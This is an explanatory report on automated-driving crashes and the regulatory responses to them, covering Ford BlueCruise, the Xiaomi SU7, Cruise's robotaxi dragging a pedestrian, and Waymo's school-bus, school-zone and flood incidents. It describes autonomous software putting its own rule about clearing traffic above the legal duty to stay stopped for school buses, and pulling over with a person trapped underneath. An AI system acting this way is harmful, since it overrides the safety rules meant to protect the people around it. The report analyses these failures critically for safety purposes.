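Dividing a car's stopping distance by its speed gives the shortest useful warning, in seconds of travel at the original speed:

$$t_{\text{warning}} = t_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{2a}$$

The second term is the time subtracted for braking. It grows in proportion to speed, from 0.8 seconds at 25 mph to 2.3 seconds at 72 mph if the car brakes at 7 m/s². The remainder is the time the driver has to react.

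| Situation | Time to the obstacle at the original speed | Used up by braking | Left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, from the first clear view | 11.9 s | 2.4 s | 9.5 s |
| San Antonio, from the second gaze warning | 8 s | 2.4 s | 5.6 s |
| Philadelphia, from the first clear view at 71 mph | 5.0 s at most | 2.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Philadelphia, the same view at 45 mph | 7.9 s at most | 1.4 s | 6.5 s |
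| Tongling, from the obstacle warning | 1.9 to 3.8 s | 2.3 s | None to 1.5 s |

The Philadelphia figures are upper limits because the Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until it swerved.

In a simulator experiment cited by the NTSB, Horrey and Wickens (2007) measured how quickly drivers responded to a hazard that appeared only once they had looked back at the road after a glance inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. These drivers were driving manually. Drivers taking over from a car that has been driving itself are likely to respond more slowly, because they may also have to find the wheel and work out what the car is doing.

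Even on the most favourable timing, the warning in Tongling gave the driver no more time than these drivers needed on average. The SU7's driver seems to have been faster, taking over after about one second, though the log records only whole seconds, so the exact time is uncertain. One of the victims' mothers told China Daily that it would be difficult to take over within two seconds in such an emergency, and the arithmetic supports her. With 62 metres available, a driver who took over after one second and braked at 7 m/s² would still have hit the barrier at about 90 km/h. With 121 metres, the same driver would have stopped about 15 metres short. Whether harder braking could have saved the three students therefore depends on the two seconds missing from the public timeline.

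Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 2 system doesn't have to give the driver any time to take over, which is reasonable only if the driver is watching the road. The SU7's earlier alerts suggest that this driver may not have been, although a driver whose hands are off the wheel can still be watching.

### The response in the United States

NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 17 January 2025, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. The agency found four more crashes in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved models with Ford's hands-on system. The agency also collected 2,004 reports of incidents that did not end in a crash, and identified a pattern of drivers complaining that the cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, often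 forcing them to brake hard. The fatal crashes were therefore probably extreme cases of a more common failure that drivers usually corrected.

The NTSB determined in March 2026 that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on automation, and in Philadelphia also because of alcohol. It found that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that the driver's speeding and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash.

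Ford stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about the system's design, not a malfunction.

The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, since drivers could switch it off and continue hands-free. It also asked for tighter limits on speeding and for driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can tell a phone from the road, which would address how both drivers got past the monitoring. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. In the same report, the board asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on these systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. The NTSB (2026) wrote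 to the Secretary of Transportation about the report in April.

A federal standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 deals with the braking problem more directly. From September 2029, most new light vehicles will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate, and the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. Late braking can still save lives. The NTSB calculated that if a car going 74 mph started braking at the point where a car going 62 mph would need to, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In a study of American crash data that the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph.

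BlueCruise remained on sale, and its drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Among the driver-assistance crashes that Ford had reported to NHTSA by December 2025, the NTSB found three that were fatal: the two described above and one involving an F-150 pickup. That count is unreliable because Ford may not hear of every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators contacted it. The board asked NHTSA to require cars with these systems to report serious crashes to the manufacturer automatically.

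Openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to ordinary cars using a device from comma.ai, has the same weakness as Ford's system. NHTSA opened an investigation into the software in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

### China's mandatory standards

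China moved to a binding standard within about 15 months of the Xiaomi crash. In September 2025 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft stating that Level 2 systems are not autonomous driving and that the driver must stay engaged throughout. The wording was partly a response to advertising. According to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, the ministry wanted to curb terms such as "zero takeover", which could encourage drivers to relax. A driver who believes such a slogan is likely to need more time to react than a late warning allows.

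The ministry completed the version for approval in April 2026, Gasgoo reported. It covers safety design, testing and the approval of new models. The ministry announced the final standard in July, and the rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, the last of which include the one in the SU7. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists requirements for data recording, how the car communicates with the driver, and user training. By then 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had combined steering and speed assistance, and more than 30 percent had navigation-assisted driving, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

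According to SESEC's *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*, a separate Chinese standard will require automatic emergency braking on light vehicles from 1 January 2028. The American braking requirement applies to most new cars 20 months later. The United States still has no equivalent of the Chinese standard for Level 2 systems, and the NTSB can only recommend one.

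## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian dragged after the first impact

In the Ford and Xiaomi crashes, a driver was supposed to take over when the software failed. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, so its software also had to control the car after a collision. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

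Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine what the car had done. Cruise (2024) filed both accounts with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data. Stanford CIS (2024), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Even so, the two accounts are by far the most detailed record of the crash, and many of their findings are unflattering to Cruise.

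### Twelve seconds on 5th Street

The woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The speed limit was 25 mph. She walked through the Cruise car's lane while both cars were still approaching, then paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, swerving left and then right. She then fell into the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

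The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car hits her |
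| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Not given | The software registers a wheel fault and starts an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

### What the software made of her before the impact

Cruise's software correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian more than 38 seconds before the car hit her and tracked her across the junction, whereas Uber's software in Tempe never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Cruise's software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But when it planned the car's path, it checked only whether either of them would enter that path, not what might happen if they hit each other. The car therefore did not slow down when the Nissan hit her, and it gained 1.5 mph before it braked.

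Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. After that it registered an unknown object that it could not track accurately, and it braked because something was occupying the space ahead. Braking for an unidentified object is a sensible safeguard, but the braking began half a second after she landed and slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before it hit her.

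### Whether an attentive driver could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. Stopping would therefore have taken at least 3.1 seconds, but the two impacts were only 2.9 seconds apart. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would have had 0.78 seconds, too little even for an expected hazard.

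Counting the full braking time overstates how long a driver needed, as it did in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. Exponent separately calculated that the car could have avoided her if its software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. A driver at the fast end of Exponent's range might just have stopped in time, though most would not have.

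The same calculation gives a worse result for the software, which was already tracking both the woman and the Nissan and doesn't need two seconds to react. Exponent says that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had responded to the Nissan hitting her. But at the speeds Exponent gives, the Cruise car was then about 23 metres from the point of impact and needed less than 7 metres to stop. Braking at once for a crash in the next lane would have had little downside on a 25 mph street. Exponent did say that the software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the car's lane contributed to the collision.

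Exponent had no such doubts about the dragging. It found that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software would either keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. According to NHTSA's recall document, this depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, so losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference at this stage. The position of the impact did matter, because the software would have made an emergency stop and kept the car there if it had detected a frontal collision with a person, but it treated a side collision as less severe.

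The software estimated the point of impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was lying so low in front of the car that the lidar sensors used in this step detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

The car first stopped in the outermost lane, which would have met the location requirement for that manoeuvre. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. If the map had been right, the car might well have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

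The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software misread as a failed wheel-speed sensor. According to passages of the Quinn Emanuel report quoted by The Autopian, the car could otherwise have kept pulling over for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The software's error therefore probably kept her from being dragged much farther.

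The San Francisco car did its avoidable harm after the impact, while following a procedure meant to make the scene safer, whereas better predictions before the impact could have prevented the whole Tempe crash. California's DMV requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", but a car can identify the least risky action only if it has correctly located the people around it. Locating them is less reliable after a collision, which can put a person where the sensors have poor coverage.

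Cruise had reasons to favour pulling over. According to Smart Cities Dive, people had complained almost from the start of service that Cruise's cars got stuck in the street, and had accused them of obstructing emergency vehicles. Moving aside is also usually helpful after a scrape with another car. But dragging a person is far more harmful than blocking a lane. If it were 10,000 times as harmful (an invented number), moving would make sense only if the software were at least 99.99 percent sure that nobody was under the car. On a freeway, staying put does more harm, so the required certainty is lower.

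Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so they would stay in place in similar cases.

### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its leaders focused on correcting them. At 3:45 the next morning, engineer Matt Wood told colleagues that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

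Cruise nevertheless kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and showed them a video that ended at the impact. That morning, senior leaders had discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided not to. On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the allegation the next day.

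Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer over an unreliable connection.

| Officials | Contact on 3 October | Did they discuss the dragging? | When they had the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video call with connection problems | No | Saw it at least in part on 3 October |
| NHTSA | Video call; the picture froze or went blank | No | Received it on 3 October, after the call |
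| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Video meeting; the two sides dispute what Cruise showed | No | Received it on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Video call with no technical problems | Yes, after officials asked | Saw it on 3 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | Telephone call; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | No | Received it on 19 October |

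Officials raised the dragging only in the meeting where the video played properly. Two Cruise employees also saw the video for the first time in that meeting, and one compared the car's second movement to a "jolt of lightning". It seems unlikely that the DMV and highway patrol officials would have missed the dragging if they had watched the same footage clearly to the end. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably tried to show the DMV the full video, but that connection problems may well have hidden the crucial part. It also concluded that the dispute did not matter, because Cruise should have told the officials what happened.

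Cruise's staff knew that the car's second movement mattered. In notes from the meeting held to prepare for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly". Another company lawyer, who attended the NHTSA call, wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. According to some of those present, Wood said during the call that moving was the last thing anyone would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody explained that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath.

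Cruise then left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he knew nothing of the dragging drafted the first report, and the deputy general counsel was responsible for approving it. In the second, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It disclosed the dragging in a third report in early November, after GM pressed it to do so.

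These omissions also affected safety. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", or extremely rare event. The cars kept running in California for three more weeks. The DMV had the power to stop them, but for part of that time it didn't know the cars might drive off with a person underneath.

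### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to show it to agencies that could tell the DMV, and the DMV did learn of it that way.

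In notes on the investigation, Luu adds that technology companies commonly behave this way and that most large ones would probably have been less open. This may explain how Cruise's staff saw their duties, but it is a poor excuse for a company that needed the state's permission to run driverless cars on public streets.

The case against Cruise is stronger for its press statements and written reports, because a bad connection can't explain what they left out. Some employees also recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved when the DMV did not ask about the dragging. That relief shows that they understood what the DMV had missed, but it doesn't prove that anyone planned to conceal the dragging.

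### The penalties and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the cars' behaviour around pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise could still test in California with a person behind the wheel. Within days it paused driverless operations in every city.

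Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff in December, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In January 2024 Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle the claim that the company had withheld information. The commission approved a $112,500 settlement that June.

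On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order, a binding settlement, under which Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and accepted closer supervision. On 14 November federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which allows a company to avoid a conviction if it keeps to the terms. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, at least for the written report.

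The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permit did far more harm, because Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM moved the work into driver assistance, including Super Cruise, its hands-free system for highways.

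## Waymo on city streets: school buses, a struck child and flooded roads

Waymo kept expanding after GM gave up on Cruise's taxis. Its cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's crash record is strongest on city streets, but its cars made serious errors there in 2025 and 2026. They repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. One car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and another drove on into a flooded stretch of road.

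The cars detected the buses and the water, but the software, or a remote worker advising it, was wrong about how the car had to respond. The child is a partial exception because an SUV hid her until the last moment, though there were plenty of signs that a child might run into the road.

### The violations in Atlanta and Austin

All 50 US states require drivers to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, extended (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The rule applies even if no child is in sight, because the bus can hide children who are about to cross.

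In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street on the bus's right, passing in front of the bus close to students who were getting off, and turning left past the stop arm on the far side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Given how many miles the fleet drove, the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

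Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district had counted 19 by 20 November. In one of them, a car drove past a bus just after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

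The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating in its area while students were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

Waymo told NHTSA that none of the violations it traced to its software defect led to a collision. A count of crashes would therefore not include them, although each one removed a protection that children rely on when they cross the road.

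Human drivers break this law too, and Education Week (2026) reported that some of the security videos show them passing buses alongside Waymo's cars. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to know how many stopped school buses each group met. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure in December 2025. Recorded violations also depend on cameras. At least some of Austin's buses have cameras that capture vehicles passing the stop arm, and a district without them would probably record fewer violations.

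### Why the cars moved off again

Waymo gave its explanation in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. With this version, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would then drive on to clear the way.

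The software recognised the bus and correctly began to yield. It wrongly predicted that the bus, which had its stop arm out, was waiting to be let through. The planning step then gave the rule about clearing the way priority over the rule about staying in place.

Cruise's car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street while following a similar rule about not blocking traffic. Companies have good reasons to write such rules. In December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut, and the company had to suspend its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. But a car must not follow such a rule when a pedestrian may be nearby.

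The error was rare enough to be easy to miss in testing. Waymo linked it to 12 police citations from a period of about seven weeks when its fleet drove about 14 million miles. That is more than a million miles per citation, although the police did not cite every violation.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. On 24 November Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo planned to file a recall for the fix. Waymo decided to do so on 2 December and filed the recall eight days later. The cars needed no further work because the November update was the remedy.

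### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district said that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that the district had counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Some of these may have happened during the rollout, in cars that did not yet have the update, but that can't explain the violations in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, or another on 25 March, reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

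The defect in the filing does not account for all the earlier violations either. Waymo said that the behaviour first appeared with the August release and that the first known case was on 22 September. But Atlanta's list goes back to May, so any case from before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, fewer than the 19 violations that Austin alone had recorded by then. The police may not have issued citations for some of the others, but it seems likely that Waymo's cars made more than one kind of error around school buses and that the main part of the update dealt with only one. Waymo said the update also included other school-bus improvements but did not describe them.

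On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. If it finds the remedy inadequate, it can press for a new or wider recall.

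NHTSA's statement shows that the update did not end the violations, but the update may have reduced them. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished installing the fix, whereas the period after the fix could run to almost a year. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if the rate fell. The public can't calculate the rate before or after the fix because NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) noted.

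Waymo responded that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and Waymo is cited only if someone records the violation and the police act on it.

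### The wrong answer from a remote assistant

In at least one violation after the fix, a person made the decisive mistake. When Waymo's software cannot reliably interpret a scene, it can send a query to a remote assistant, who replies with information or advice but does not drive the car.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph speed limit. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next.

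An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

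The software had stopped the car and described the scene accurately in its question. If the car had stayed stopped, it would have obeyed the law. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". Four cars had just driven past, which might have made the signals look inactive, but that is a guess.

A remote assistant's job is in some ways easier than that of Uber's safety operator, because the assistant responds to a prompt. But the assistant has to judge a scene from a distance without having watched it develop, and may have less information about it than the software does.

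In a safer design, the software could act on a "yes" at once but ask for a second opinion before acting on a "no" if the car's cameras still show a stop arm, because a wrong "no" sends the car past children who may be crossing, while a wrong "yes" only makes an empty car wait briefly.

A month earlier, in its December letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo what remote assistants did around school buses and what criteria they or the software used to decide that a car could proceed. A Senate investigation later raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants, School Bus Fleet reported.

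The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). That would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

The NTSB announced the school-bus investigation on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 that morning, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site.

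Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out on the kerb side of the last one, went towards its front and ran across the street between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to move to the kerb. This was much safer than the Cruise car's automatic pullover.

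Waymo defended the car's driving in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), saying that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked hard, slowing the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at impact. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

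### What the modelled driver leaves out

Waymo published its first model of this kind in 2022. It was called NIEON, short for a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", and it estimates how quickly such a driver would respond to an imminent crash and how they would then brake or steer (techyes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance*). Engineers put this imaginary driver into a simulation of a real situation and compare the result with what the software did. Waymo and the Delft University of Technology later developed a model called the Reference Driver to explain how people make split-second decisions to avoid a crash (techyes' *Waymo reference driver model surprise avoid collision*).

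Unlike most real drivers, the imaginary driver never gets tired or looks at a phone. But the comparison starts when the danger appears, so it tests how the driver reacts at a given speed, not whether a sensible driver would have been going that fast.

Koopman objects to that choice of speed. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and would never have needed a panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argued more broadly that companies often call a crash physically unavoidable without asking how a careful, competent driver would have handled the risk beforehand.

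Waymo's figures can be used to compare the effects of reaction time and speed. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7 m/s², the car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the modelled driver needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The modelled driver therefore starts to brake 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. In the table, these reactions stay the same and only the speed at which each approaches the girl changes.

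| Speed before braking | Waymo's software | Modelled human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Just stops in time | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The 15 mph result for the software is close, and Waymo rounded the speeds behind it. But a human driver who had slowed to 10 mph would have done better than the software did at 17 mph, despite reacting more slowly. A slower car would also have given the girl more time to cross. She came from the car's left and its right corner hit her, so she had almost cleared its path.

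Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco defended the car's speed, telling KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. He is right, and the car was 8 mph under the limit, though it had only just turned the corner. Waymo can therefore reasonably claim that its car did better than many drivers would have, but it has not shown that the car did as well as a careful driver would have.

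NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which would have justified slowing down. A driver who sees these at half past eight on a school day expects that a child might run out. Software can detect all of these and still plan an ordinary speed if it accounts only for the paths of people already in view.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time. It said it would examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB published preliminary findings in March that did not give a probable cause. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its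 video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, and slowed the car but did not stop it. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a defect might cause its cars to do this on higher-speed roads when they detect a lane that could be too flooded to drive through. A car that enters such water can go out of control.

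Waymo did not explain in the filing why the problem was limited to faster roads. One plausible reason is that stopping for a false alarm is more dangerous at higher speeds. Cameras, lidar and radar detect the surface of water but not its depth, so a harmless puddle can look like a dangerous flood. Stopping for every puddle would be a nuisance on a 25 mph street, and on a 40 mph road it would also risk a rear-end collision.

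Slowing down is a reasonable first response to that uncertainty, since it gives the software more time to examine the water and shortens the car's stopping distance. But if the doubt remains, the car has to stop, because driving into deep water slowly is not much better than driving into it quickly.

The recall covered 3,791 cars that used Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, with software dating back to March 2022. The cars may therefore have had this weakness for four years before it led to a recall, perhaps because they seldom encountered deep water on faster roads.

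On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where its cars could drive at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy narrows the operational design domain but does not change how the software responds to flooded roads. It works as long as Waymo can predict where the water will be, which is harder in a sudden storm. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

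The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction the previous November, and school hours are much easier to predict than floods.

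## Waymo on freeways, 2025 to 2026: construction zones and the California ban

Waymo carried passengers on surface streets for years before it opened its freeway service in November 2025. A year later its taxis were making more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, but California had barred them from the state's freeways. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as is commonly claimed, self-driving cars coped with highways and failed in cities.

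Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for roadworks. Nobody was hurt, so the case against them depends on how likely an injury was and how severe it would have been.

### Why freeways came last

California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's use of freeways for passengers in early March 2024, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The service opened 20 months later, so the commission did not cause the delay. In April 2024, Waymo still put a human driver in any car that used a Bay Area freeway. The most likely reason for the delay is that a driverless car has nobody to take over and often cannot safely stop where it is.

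Waymo first gathered freeway experience with safety drivers who could correct the software. But most freeway miles are uneventful, and a car may cover a great many of them before it meets a newly closed lane at night. Waymo presents the rest of its preparation as continuing in service, which means some of the learning happens after the safety driver has left the car. After the November recalls, a spokesperson told the news site Gizmodo that recalls were standard steps in validating and refining the technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

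An incident during the supervised period looks like an early warning. At about 9:30 pm on 16 April 2024, an empty Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot pulled over in a coned-off area by a Highway 101 on-ramp. Other drivers and five more Waymo cars followed it into the closure. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that the first car had stopped in "a safe location, out of the traffic lane". The car could not reroute because the only other way out was the freeway, which it was not allowed to use without a driver. On the slow ramp, stopping in a closed area only held up traffic, and Waymo's staff cleared all six cars within 30 minutes.

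Waymo began freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, then added Miami in May 2026 and Austin that September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Thirteen entries in five weeks

Waymo listed the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into pre-planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures.

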